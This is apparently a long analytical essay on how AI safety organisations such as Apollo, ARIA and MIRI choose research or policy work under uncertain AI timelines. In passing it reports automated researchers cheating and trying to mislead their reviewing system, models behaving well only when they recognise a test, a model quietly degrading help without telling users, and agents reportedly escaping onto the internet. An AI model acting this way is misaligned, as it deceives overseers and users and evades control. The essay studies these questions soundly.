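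If such changes doubled the number of people working on deception tests from 200 to 400, the value of adding fifteen more would halve, from 0.015 points to about 0.0075. The team might also have built a tool only a year before a developer would have. That year could matter a great deal if transformative AI were three years away, but much less if it were fifteen years away. If AI comes late and developers catch up, such work therefore loses more of its value than Greenblatt's argument about transfer suggests.

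Hobbhahn replies that companies racing each other will not cover all the safety research that needs doing. Ordinary businesses might eventually sell safety tools, but he expects that to take years, and thinks people without experience in the field would struggle to prepare for dangers that have not yet appeared. His reply is weaker for tools that the leading companies may build themselves, such as monitors. When he wrote his plan in early 2025, he thought hardly anyone had tried hard to make monitors work, but he also wanted every leading company to have a full team building them. If the companies follow his advice, outside groups will have less to add.

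Independent testing is harder for a developer to replace, because the public has reason to doubt a company's assessment of its own product. In autumn 2026, Apollo called for outside evaluators to have deep and lasting access to frontier companies and to report their findings publicly. It has also begun testing developers' safeguards for agents, starting with Anthropic's. But an outside group still depends on the company for access, as METR does at Anthropic.

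### Whether it works on stronger systems

Hobbhahn accepts that his case for products fails if their lessons do not carry over to much more capable AI. He expects the first systems able to automate AI safety research to resemble today's language models, with longer training on longer tasks. In that case, evaluation software would need only modest changes. Monitors could also keep working for a while even if a model's reasoning became unreadable, because the model would still act through computer code and other forms that people can read. He says the argument should not convince anyone who thinks safety depends mainly on theoretical progress in areas such as agent foundations.

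Apollo's own experience partly supports the sceptics. In a September 2025 interview for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Hobbhahn told Robert Wiblin that models' ability to recognise tests was improving faster than researchers' ability to test them. A model that recognises a test may behave well only because it is being tested. By May 2026 Apollo had made evaluations its second priority because it thought they could not show what the next generation of models would do. It now mainly studies how training shapes a model's aims, and whether longer and more complex training makes misalignment worse. In autumn 2026, Hobbhahn told the US Senate that the tools for detecting misaligned AI were degrading.

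An organisation that chose quickly usable work found within three years that it also needed more basic research. Its earlier tests still helped, because they gave it real examples of scheming that it could study. But a team that takes this approach can expect to replace its tools often, which uses up part of the time it saved by choosing a short project.

Hobbhahn answers that the tools only have to work until AI systems can safely take over alignment research, not on every future system, though he admits that his argument is less clear for superintelligent AI. This narrower goal is much more achievable for a small team. But relying on AI systems for alignment research means the plan can fail even if every tool works as designed, because people might not be able to tell whether that research is any good.

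A commenter on *A pragmatic vision for interpretability*, the post in which Nanda's team set out its new approach, doubted that scientists can identify the most important breakthroughs by asking in advance how each project will be useful. The commenter asked how Newton or Darwin could have predicted the uses of their discoveries. For a group that expects transformative AI within three years, such breakthroughs may come too late to matter. But if the whole field chooses research this way and AI takes longer than expected, nobody will be working on them.

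### Whether customers pull the research away

A company that sells safety tools can drift towards whatever its customers will pay for. Hobbhahn calls this "getting pulled sideways". A firm might start by selling safety evaluations to AI developers, then find that the developers pay more for capability tests or training environments. He also worries about motivated reasoning, including his own, because a founder can nearly always argue that extra profit today will pay for more safety work later.

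Even a product that keeps to its purpose may have unwanted effects. Someone replying to Hobbhahn suggested that monitors make AI agents more reliable, so businesses will use more agents and building frontier models will become more profitable. The added reliability is the negative tax that AE Studio looks for, but here it is a possible harm. Hobbhahn agreed that monitors would probably make commercial AI more useful, but thought that their effect on frontier development would be tiny compared with that of the hundreds of people who work on it full-time. He judged the risk low and the benefits high. That may be right for one small company, but he also expects billion-dollar safety companies to emerge, and their effect would be harder to dismiss.

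Apollo has set up some safeguards. It reserves the third seat on its board, and the sixth once the board is large enough, for "mission directors" who are independent of the company and its funders. They have a mandate to put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. Apollo also paid the original non-profit an independently assessed price for the intellectual property it took over, and said it was working on further protections.

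Kokotajlo holds one of three seats, and mission directors would hold two of six on a larger board. The announcement mentions no veto, so the other directors may be able to outvote them. Research and sales also overlap, even though the product arm is separate. By May 2026, Apollo's monitoring team had one group for research and another for products, and the company intended each group's work to inform the other's. Lessons from customers are supposed to improve safety research this way, but customers could also end up deciding what the researchers study.

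## Starting slow research for AI systems to finish

Hobbhahn's plan relies on AI systems eventually taking over alignment research. If they do, a small team may not have to finish everything it starts. Vladimir Nesov (2025) used this possibility to defend slow research in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, posted on the online forum LessWrong that April. He argued that people could reasonably start a project that would take them decades to finish, even if transformative AI was only years or months away.

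Partial progress on a research direction is valuable even before AI systems can do research, because it helps people direct those systems later. People can only hand over a direction they can describe, and they describe it best when researchers have already made some progress on it. Even a very incomplete agenda can serve as a prompt that points the AI at a particular problem. Without one, people have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to study. People can also direct the AI better when they understand the problem better themselves.

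Nesov was thinking especially of agent foundations and decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose between actions. He thought interpretability and control were more likely to be useful soon, so they needed this defence less.

Nesov's argument for slow research works even if transformative AI comes early, whereas the usual defence is that it may come late. If the fifteen researchers could hand their unfinished theory to AI systems, it would keep some of its value instead of losing all of it. A commenter on Nesov's post, Charbel-Raphaël, guessed that short timelines make such research about ten times less useful. On the invented figures, that would leave the unfinished theory worth 0.01 points, against 0.015 for the finished deception tests. The team would still choose the tests if it were sure that AI would arrive between years two and ten, but it would switch to the theory if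 the reduction were less than about sevenfold.

The handover matters much less to a team that is unsure when transformative AI will arrive. With the 30% chance of finishing assumed earlier, the theory is worth 0.03 points without a handover. Adding a tenth of its full value whenever the team doesn't finish raises that to 0.037 at most.

### The same premise as a reason to stop

A funder can also abandon a project because it expects AI to do research soon. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research for the British government, did this with part of its Safeguarded AI programme. The programme was developing mathematical tools to provide assurance about AI that controls physical systems. It also planned to pay a dedicated team to build specialised AI systems that could use those tools. Conjecture, an AI safety company, had applied to the programme.

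David Dalrymple, the programme's director, cancelled the selection of that team shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he wrote that every frontier model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected, and that METR's measurements showed the same pattern. He had come to think he would probably select nobody, because he now expected frontier models to supply many of the necessary capabilities "by default".

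Dalrymple instead decided to expand the mathematical toolkit to cover software, hardware and systems of several AI agents as well. His leading idea for a demonstration was a firewall with a mathematical proof that it works as specified. He wanted results sooner, and computer security gives faster feedback than physical infrastructure. He also expected AI systems to carry out longer and more complex research, and wanted people to have a good way of overseeing it. It is much harder for an AI system to cheat on a proof than on ordinary software tests, because a proof covers every case and not only those that someone thought to include. ARIA planned to publish the toolkit so that frontier companies could train their models to use it.

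Nesov and Dalrymple both expected AI to do research soon, but they were considering different kinds of work. Better general models would have made the specialised systems redundant. They wouldn't necessarily produce a theory of agents, because nobody might ask them to. The rule that follows is to start work that AI systems would neglect or do badly without a human beginning, and to leave work that they would do just as well later. Counting only what AI systems go on to finish:

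value of starting now = chance that AI systems continue the work × (value of the result with a head start − value of the result without one)

Dalrymple judged that the difference in brackets had become small for the specialised systems. The difference could be large for agent foundations, but the chance that anyone uses AI to continue that work may be low.

The rule also helps decide which tasks within a project to do first. Nikola Jurkovic, who also replied to Nesov, advised delaying projects that need a lot of engineering until AI makes engineering cheap. Another commenter gave ageing research as an example of work to start now, because it depends on following people for many years and a later AI system cannot go back and collect the data. A third thought the most useful things to hand over were a way to verify an approach and evidence about whether it could work, which favours doing the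 hardest part first. The fifteen researchers would therefore concentrate on defining their terms, working out what a good answer would look like and looking for flaws that could invalidate the theory, and would leave long calculations and software for later.

### What AI researchers have managed so far

Chen and colleagues built automated researchers that provide good evidence that AI can already do some alignment research. Five of them worked in parallel on each of ten failures, such as sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief). They had up to 48 hours and shared their results on a forum and a leaderboard. Each tried to improve a model's scores on three to five public benchmarks at once without making the model much less capable. Chen and colleagues kept another benchmark hidden to check whether the improvements carried over. For all ten failures, the top method on the leaderboard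 improved on the original model's score on the hidden benchmark.

The 28 human researchers contributed 30 ideas, covering seven of the failures. On average, the automated researchers overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours, and each cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the automated researchers' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck.

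They also tested something close to Nesov's claim that AI researchers need direction. The automated researchers started from a human idea in 30 runs and chose their own in another 30. Both groups did about equally well. For problems with a clear score, a person's suggestion about where to start seems to add little. But both groups had first read the same survey of published research, so the result does not show that AI researchers can do without human work.

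Other results suggest that automated researchers depend heavily on existing literature. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature survey from a run on sycophancy, the automated researchers closed 20.7% of the gap to a perfect score instead of 29.4%, though this compared only one run of each kind. Across all runs, the automated researchers also tended to settle on whichever method dominated the literature. On sycophancy, 98% of their proposals used the same basic approach, and on power-seeking 95% did. If future systems behave the same way, they may overlook an agenda that has almost no literature. This supports Nesov's advice to write something down now, but suggests that a substantial body of work would help more than a single idea.

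Agent foundations has no benchmark to improve, so a closer comparison is an experiment in which AI agents answered open-ended questions. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment, which used the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a model's input data have changed. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to answer each question, with $3,000 to spend on using the model and separate credits for experiments. The original authors then graded the agent's papers as they would conference submissions.

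They gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents did almost all the engineering themselves. They reviewed the literature, fixed problems with rented computers and ran hundreds of experiments. People had to step in mainly to repair one software bug, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. The agents' first hypotheses also resembled those of the human authors.

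The agents were much worse at deciding what to do next. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other discarded its ideas after small tests, then argued that what it was looking for could not exist. Their own review tool rejected every draft, often for the same reasons the human authors later gave, and the agents responded by adding caveats. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, they saw most of the same failures.

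Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that AI had written them, and had already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is near. They plan to repeat the experiment with newer models, which may do better. Still, the failures were serious enough that a team could not have expected the agents of mid-2026 to finish a ten-year theory.

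The result is better for Nesov's argument than it first appears, because the agents lacked judgement about which approaches to pursue and when to give up on them, and a good unfinished agenda would contain some of that judgement. Neither study tested whether such an agenda helps. The automated researchers in the first study received single ideas for problems that already had a scoring metric, and the agents in the second received a question without hints about promising approaches. Researchers could test this directly by giving some agents a half-finished agenda and others only its opening question, then asking experts to compare the results.

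### Who gets to run the research

Jurkovic's main objection to Nesov was that AI agents inside a leading company will pursue a direction only if the company's leaders choose it or defer to AI systems that choose it. If those leaders do not respect an agenda, the work on it will probably have been wasted. He therefore thought researchers should make their agendas credible and get wide agreement on how those agendas would reduce risk. He also expected companies to hire human experts for a time to supervise large numbers of agents, and to favour people with recognised credentials or good relations with the company. Some of this conflicts with his advice to delay engineering, because a working system may impress a company more than a theory does.

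John Wentworth disagreed that company leaders would matter much. He argued that no developer had a lasting lead, and that outsiders could use AI for their own research agendas as long as one developer kept selling a model close to the best. He thought researchers should learn to use AI systems productively instead of trying to persuade executives.

Lucas Teixeira replied that the companies would still control most of the computing power and would keep more of it for themselves once AI could automate research, so outside alignment research would fall behind. Thane Ruthenis added that once the companies' strongest models became very useful for cyberattacks, the companies might stop selling them or sell them only to vetted customers. He suggested that a sympathetic company arrange early access to research-level models and share it with trusted alignment researchers.

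A year later, something close to Ruthenis's scenario happened. In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to a limited group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, because of the damage its hacking abilities could do. On 9 June, the company released Claude Fable 5 for general use at less than half the price. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* reports that Anthropic described the two models as similarly capable. Outsiders had waited about two months, a short enough delay for Wentworth's plan to work.

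Some of Fable 5's restrictions applied to AI research. At first, the model would give less effective help with frontier AI development without telling the user. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic and decided to make the restriction visible after criticism. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Fable 5 now passes such requests to a weaker model. The company says it is targeting work such as building systems to train frontier models or designing AI chips, and that the vast majority of AI research should be unaffected.

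Agent theory has little in common with chip design, so the fifteen researchers would probably not notice much difference. But Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's strongest model because of the limits on AI research, and Mint's *Anthropic’s new fable AI model is met with user backlash over restrictions* reports complaints that Fable 5 blocked harmless questions about mathematics, biology and chemistry.

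Access also proved easy to lose. On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. It restored access on 1 July. Even if Anthropic had been able to check, foreign nationals on a London team would have lost access.

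Wentworth was broadly right about 2026, but the same delay could matter much more later. On METR's measurement, the length of task that AI can complete has recently doubled every 3.6 months. At that rate, a model two months behind the best can complete tasks about two-thirds as long. If progress became four times faster, the same delay would leave outsiders with a model that could complete tasks only about a fifth as long. AI systems might well become able to finish a difficult theory while progress is that fast.

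Computing costs are a smaller obstacle for now, since a small organisation can afford several projects at $3,000 each. Low costs don't resolve Teixeira's point about relative speed, because a company could run thousands of such projects to make AI more capable while the small team runs ten to make it safe.

### Whether people could trust the result

Charbel-Raphaël worried that an unfinished theory might be wrong, and that AI systems would then build on its mistakes. He suggested that it might be better to give AI less guidance of higher quality, perhaps about methods or verification. Nesov values an agenda for its ability to steer AI research, but the greater that ability, the more damage a bad agenda can do. A team can reduce the danger by recording its doubts and the results that would prove its agenda wrong, though it may not recognise its own worst assumptions.

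He also suspected motivated reasoning, because researchers who have spent years on theory have an obvious interest in believing it still matters. That is a good reason to examine the argument carefully, but it doesn't make it wrong. A team that takes the argument seriously should also be willing to change how it works, for example by postponing engineering or writing up ideas before they are finished. If its plans don't change at all, the team is probably using the argument as an excuse.

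The AI that finishes the research might be untrustworthy, and some people who replied to Nesov thought this undermined the whole plan. One said he was assuming that an AI capable of such work would have little tendency to pursue aims of its own, and another answered that existing systems were already like that. Later evidence counts against that answer. Chen and colleagues caught their automated researchers cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the AI only resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, but in eight it tried to mislead the system that reviewed its proposals. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported as best came from cheating, but they warn that their automated researchers were not trying very hard to avoid detection.

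Even an AI that isn't trying to deceive anyone could produce misleading research. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that alignment involves many tasks with no clear standard of success, on which human judgement is systematically flawed. If developers train AI on human approval, the remaining mistakes will tend to be the ones people are least likely to notice. Copies of one model may also make the same mistakes, so agreement between them is weak evidence. In most sciences, later experiments eventually expose such errors, but developers might deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the errors in alignment research.

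Bowkis and colleagues count steering a body of research among these tasks. Their argument therefore supports Nesov's reluctance to leave the choice of direction to AI, but it also gives people less reason to trust their own choice. In agent foundations, an AI system might produce a flawless proof about agents that bear little resemblance to any real AI. Software like Dalrymple's toolkit could check the proof, but people would still have to judge whether it used the right definitions. Starting before AI can do the rest would also give a team time to learn to make that judgement.

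The plan also requires AI that can do the research to arrive long enough before AI that is too dangerous to control. David Manheim, who agreed with Nesov, thought this gap could be long, because superintelligence might take many more years even if an early form of general AI comes soon. A commenter called Haiku thought that safety research was far behind capabilities research and could not outpace it even from an equal start. Haiku dismissed the handover argument as a way for researchers to feel better about their existing work, and considered AI governance necessary and more tractable. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had worked on agent foundations for many years, had already withdrawn from most technical research.

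## Leaving technical research to try to slow AI down

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because he assumed that a more intelligent system would also be more moral. By about 2003 he had decided that his assumption was wrong, and MIRI turned to alignment. From 2013 it concentrated on agent foundations. According to MIRI's history, its leaders began to worry in 2017 that smarter-than-human AI might arrive fairly soon, and they added a more engineering-heavy programme.

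MIRI kept most of the new programme secret. Its researchers wanted to build AI that would be easier to align, without relying on gradient descent, the method of small repeated corrections that trains today's neural networks. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, wrote in *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that the project had "largely failed". He didn't know whether to blame the team's execution, the difficulty of the subject or the theory. But he thought the work was too slow given how soon advanced AI might arrive, and that a field with a deadline should give up on slow projects and look for better ones.

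Some staff left and others tried to rescue the research. MIRI considered hosting many different approaches, much as AE Studio later did. Instead it spent 2021 and 2022 looking for a more promising plan and explaining publicly why it was so pessimistic. It kept its agent foundations team but did not try to expand it.

### The case for the pivot

In January 2024, MIRI announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. It thought alignment research was very unlikely to advance quickly enough to prevent human extinction. It had also become more hopeful about governments, because the release of ChatGPT had started a much wider debate about the dangers of AI.

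Several events in 2023 surprised MIRI. Yudkowsky's article in TIME magazine, which called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, was the most viewed on the magazine's website for a week. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. US Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer opened a forum on AI by asking his guests, including MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, how likely they thought a doomsday scenario was.

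MIRI wanted the major governments to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood it far better. If they would not agree to a halt, MIRI wanted them to build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical ability to stop dangerous AI development later.

MIRI gave up on research mainly because it thought alignment was so hard. Someone answering comments on its behalf suggested that a solution was very likely generations away. Short timelines mattered less to the decision. In autumn 2023, most of MIRI's researchers took part in a poll on when artificial general intelligence would arrive, and their median answer was nine years, which is nearly long enough for the ten-year theory in the earlier example.

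### Two small probabilities

MIRI wrote that policy efforts seemed "very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan it knew of seemed even less likely to succeed. To choose between policy and research, a team also needs to know how much good a halt would do and how much its own work would change each approach's chance of success.

MIRI published no figures, so the following formula and numbers are only an illustration. Let h be the chance that governments halt AI in time, s the chance that people solve alignment if they do, and r the chance that people solve it in time without a halt. Then:

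chance of a good outcome = h × s + (1 − h) × r

Suppose the chance of a halt is 5%, and the chance of a good outcome is 50% with a halt and 2% without one. The overall chance of a good outcome is then 4.4%. Raising the chance of a halt by one percentage point adds 0.48 points to that total, while raising the chance of a good outcome without a halt by one point adds 0.95. A team should therefore move to policy only if it could raise the chance of a halt by about twice as much as its technical research would have raised the chance of a good outcome without one. If the fifteen researchers could raise the latter by 0.01 points, they would need to raise the chance of a halt by about 0.02 points, or one in 5,000.

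The ratio changes greatly with the other assumptions. The table keeps the chance of a halt at 5%.

| Chance of solving alignment without a halt (r) | Chance with a halt (s) | Points the team must add to h for each point it could add to r |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% | 1.1 |
| 2% | 50% | 2.0 |
| 2% | 10% | 12 |
| 50% | 80% | 3.2 |

The first row is closest to MIRI's view, because MIRI has little hope without a halt and wants one that lasts as long as necessary. The third row could describe a halt that ends after a couple of years. In the last row, alignment is much easier and a halt adds less.

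MIRI also had a reason to think it could affect h more than most groups. It argued in its communications strategy that many organisations agreed with it in private but asked for less in public. Few were openly calling for a worldwide shutdown, so one more group could make a larger difference. AE Studio makes the same neglectedness argument about research.

### What MIRI did next

MIRI built up a communications team and started a technical governance team, which studies how governments could monitor and enforce limits on AI. The governance team began with two people, according to Harlan Stewart's newsletter for MIRI. By June 2024, MIRI had stopped supporting its agent foundations researchers. A commenter discussing that month's newsletter said MIRI's leaders no longer had enough hope in the research to pay for it, though the commenter was glad it existed.

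The pivot changed MIRI's work far more than its spending. MIRI spent $7.7 million in 2020, the most it spent in any year from 2019 to 2024, and by its own estimate about $7.1 million in 2025. In its end-of-year appeal, MIRI (2025) expected to spend about $8 million in 2026, including $3.2 million on outreach and $2.3 million on research. That research was mostly on governance, with a small amount on alignment.

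The largest communications project was Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. It reached seventh place on the New York Times non-fiction list, but cost MIRI far more to produce and promote than it earned. The governance team worked on what governments would need to do. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) compares four scenarios and finds an unacceptable risk of catastrophe in all but the one where countries build an off switch and halt. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft agreement that would stop dangerous advances but let people keep using today's safe applications.

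MIRI's funding was seriously uncertain, because donors who had paid for mathematics might not pay for a political campaign. MIRI expected to end 2024 with $16 million in reserve, enough for just over two years. A year later it expected to have $10 million. It set out to raise $6 million and received $3.4 million, including matching funds. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) then reported gifts of $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor. The new money, most of it from these two donors, roughly tripled MIRI's reserves.

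By June 2026, MIRI was publishing daily news and commentary on AI and calling for the United States to lead a worldwide halt, as it explained in *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026). Connor Leahy has made a similar move, from Conjecture to the campaign group ControlAI.

### Mathematicians in politics

In a footnote to the January 2024 announcement, Lisa Thiergart, who managed MIRI's research, disagreed with the new priorities. She accepted that MIRI could help with policy in the short term, but thought its longer-term advantage over other groups lay more in research. She wanted it to do technical work that regulators could use, such as developing safety standards. She also thought persuading scientists and decision-makers at AI companies was more promising than hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years.

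Almost three years later, Thiergart's doubts about quick regulation look justified, at least for the US federal government. MIRI itself admitted that it was new to politics and very likely making mistakes. But its advantage in research mattered little if the research had almost no chance of succeeding, and it could hire people with the skills it lacked. The governance team also does some of the work Thiergart wanted, and she was one of its first two members.

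### Whether research was really so hopeless

A commenter on the announcement thought people might solve alignment within ten years, perhaps much sooner. The commenter estimated that only about 10 to 20 people had tried original approaches, and that many of them shared the same basic assumptions. A field can look hopeless shortly before a breakthrough. Nineteenth-century physicists spent decades searching for the ether because they were committed to the idea of absolute rest, and then Einstein made rapid progress with different concepts.

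The example shows that such breakthroughs happen, but not how often. It does expose a weakness in MIRI's case, because one team's failed secret programme is limited evidence about what other people could achieve. Soares's uncertainty about why the programme failed weakens that evidence further. A funder who raised r from 2% to 10% because of this argument would need the political route to offer more, but might still prefer it if a long halt seemed achievable.

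Other critics think AI is much less dangerous than MIRI claims. One commenter on the communications strategy put the risk of extinction below 20% and complained that MIRI rarely makes predictions that anyone could check before the catastrophe. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a similar complaint about the book. They work at Mechanize, which sells to AI developers and so would lose business if AI development halted.

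Yudkowsky has answered that it can be easier to predict where a process will end than what will happen along the way. That is sometimes true, but a theory that predicts the climate in 2100 usually predicts something about 2040 too. Without such intermediate predictions, outsiders have little reason to share MIRI's confidence. But they may not need that confidence to support slowing AI down. One commenter who thought MIRI was overconfident put the risk from failed alignment at about 50%, and considered that more than enough to justify something like a pause.

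### Credibility and the use of the time

A campaign that tells millions of people alignment is nearly impossible could lose their trust if researchers appear to solve it. Someone raised this with MIRI in 2024, adding that the apparent progress might not be real, since most people can't tell real progress from false. The public could also lose trust in everyone else who wants a pause. MIRI's defenders replied that it should say what it believes, and that people should trust it less if it turns out to be wrong. That position is honest, but it doesn't protect the other groups that want a pause.

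If transformative AI arrives late, the delay would damage MIRI less than a group that names a year, because the title of MIRI's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives no date. In *The Problem* (2024), MIRI was reluctant to rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, but said it would be only "moderately surprised" to wait two decades. Audiences may still remember the urgent warning better than MIRI's uncertainty about timing.

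A halt also requires researchers who can use the extra time. When MIRI let its agent foundations team go, one reader asked why an organisation campaigning for a pause would not want to fund the work that the pause was meant to allow. Yudkowsky and Soares take the unusual view that people at today's level of intelligence should not attempt alignment at all, and should first find ways to make people more intelligent. But MIRI said it was unlikely to work on that directly, so its plan depends on others doing it.

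In the illustration, the value of preparing for a halt depends on how likely one is. If the chance of a halt is 5%, raising s by one point improves the chance of a good outcome by only 0.05 points. At 50%, the improvement is 0.5 points. So MIRI could reasonably put politics first in 2024 and still need to fund research again if its campaign began to succeed. A halt of several decades would leave time to train new researchers, but one of two years would not.

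The field can pursue technical research and try to slow AI down at the same time. Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of RLHF, leads the Alignment Research Center, which is working on a theoretical backup plan in case current alignment methods fail completely. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he also argues that companies should probably slow down now, but adds that simply shutting AI down is harder than it sounds.

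### What happened in 2026

In late July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary. Fortune listed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories. The request resembles MIRI's off switch, but the employees did not ask for a halt. Mowshowitz supported the statement in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and stressed that it did not yet ask companies to change their pace. He wrote in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that almost all the signatories still wanted better AI products and mainly wanted to avoid an extreme acceleration.

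Calls to slow AI grew stronger in September. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives" (Nolan, 2026, in Fortune). Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said they wanted to slow development. President Donald Trump refused because he saw AI as a contest with China that the United States had to win. In *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Garekar (2026) judged that major safety laws or global cooperation were unlikely before a serious incident.

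Later that month, Trump and the heads of the leading companies signed a voluntary accord. It relies largely on internal and external auditors, according to WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*. Reuters reported that the companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of December and to have minimum internal controls by 31 January 2027. None of these commitments limits how capable the companies' models may be. MIRI had warned in 2024 that ordinary politics would turn strong proposals into ineffective compromises, and so far the accord fits that description.

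The November elections gave Democrats control of the next Congress, but Trump could veto its laws. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin counts at least 250 Democratic seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Even if every Democrat voted to override a veto, they would still need up to 40 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Wiblin thinks narrower measures could pass, perhaps including protection for whistleblowers and "kill switches". He also cites polls in which 67% of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly and only 2% say too slowly. Some lawmakers want to go much further, including Representative Yassamin Ansari, who has called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

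A worldwide halt would also need China to take part. Jeremie Harris, who co-founded the security consultancy Gladstone AI, thinks a treaty has no chance because the US Senate would have to ratify it. In an interview with Liron Shapira, he predicted that Trump and Xi Jinping would negotiate only after an AI accident had killed people, and said that nobody yet had the technology to verify a deal. MIRI had already argued in 2024 that early groundwork could become useful after a disaster.

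A more modest slowdown may not need China's agreement. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not learn from the Americans. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to copy, so the United States might keep its lead. This makes a slowdown more likely than the halt MIRI wants, but it would gain less time.

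### How much MIRI can claim

MIRI's campaign probably affected this debate, but nobody has measured by how much. Several members of Congress told MIRI that the book had influenced their thinking, and Representative Brad Sherman held up a copy in Congress in January 2026. These reports come from MIRI and the book's authors, and none of them links the book to a vote or law. In 2025, a potential donor asked MIRI which of its past projects had succeeded and how it could tell. MIRI said it was too early to judge the book's impact with confidence, and planned to hire someone to measure which messages worked.

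People had plenty of other reasons to worry. In their review of the year, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) describe an Anthropic model with the hacking ability of a nation state, and OpenAI agents that escaped onto the internet and attacked other companies. The employees who signed the July statement could see from their own work how quickly AI was improving. MIRI may have made it easier for them to speak openly, but they might well have spoken without MIRI.

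The debate is also much less neglected than it was in 2024. A small organisation that starts warning the public now would join company executives, members of Congress and well-funded campaigns. Far fewer people can work out how one country could check that another had stopped training dangerous models. The fifteen researchers could contribute more to that problem than by writing opinion articles, and they would not have to leave technical work.

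## Keeping slow programmes because the date is uncertain

A team can justify continuing a slow project without believing that transformative AI is far away, as long as it has a reasonable chance of finishing first. Toby Ord thinks most people should allow for that chance, because experts have disagreed about the date for years. In his March 2026 essay for Forethought, he points out that these experts come from different fields and rely on evidence that no single person can fully judge. Anyone who settles on a narrow range of years has to assume that equally well-informed people who disagree are almost certainly wrong.

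Individual forecasts also tend to be broad. Epoch AI summarised the leading estimates in 2023, and the middle 80% of each one spanned at least fifty years. Ord's forecast has a median of 2038, and its middle 80% runs from three to a hundred years away.

Ord uses a book to show how uncertainty about the date affects planning. A book takes about five years to plan, sell, write and publish before it has much influence, and he puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five. The book therefore keeps about 80% of the value it would have with no deadline. Ord once hesitated to write *The Precipice*, his book about the largest risks to humanity, because he feared AI was too close. He now considers it one of the best things he has done.

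If the fifteen researchers began their ten-year theory in January 2027, they would have slightly more than an even chance of finishing in time on Ord's forecast, and a 24% chance on Kokotajlo's forecast from earlier in 2026. If they trusted both men equally, they would average the two and get a little under 40%. A slow project keeps much of its value if one credible forecaster gives late dates, however early the other forecasts are. But a broad forecast doesn't help if little of its probability falls after the project's finishing date.

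The averaging also depends on whose forecasts the team trusts. In July, Ord repeated his median forecast of 2038, four months before METR published its estimate of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. If Lifland and his colleagues are right that there is a 35–65% chance of AI surpassing top experts before 2028, a five-year project started now would lose at least that share of its value.

### Hedging and betting

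Ord recommends hedging against AI arriving early, which means giving early dates somewhat more effort than their probability alone would justify, because the world would be least prepared then. Betting, by contrast, means acting as though AI will definitely come early. If the chance of arrival within five years is 20%, a field of 100 teams might hedge by assigning 50 of them to prepare for that case, whereas assigning 95 would be betting.

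Ord thinks governments, academics and civil society should hedge much more. He suspects that people who already work on AI risk may have begun to bet, though he admits it is hard to know everything they are working on. Greenblatt, who replied that most people should still focus on short timelines, would set the hedge much higher.

If transformative AI arrives later, the world will also have changed by then. Ord imagines it arriving in 2035, two presidential elections from now. Other companies might be leading, China might have overtaken the West in chips, and high unemployment might have made voters much keener on regulation. He therefore advises people with long plans to rely less on the details of today's world and to be more open to ideas that wouldn't work yet. Building a small organisation's whole programme around one developer's current products goes against this advice.

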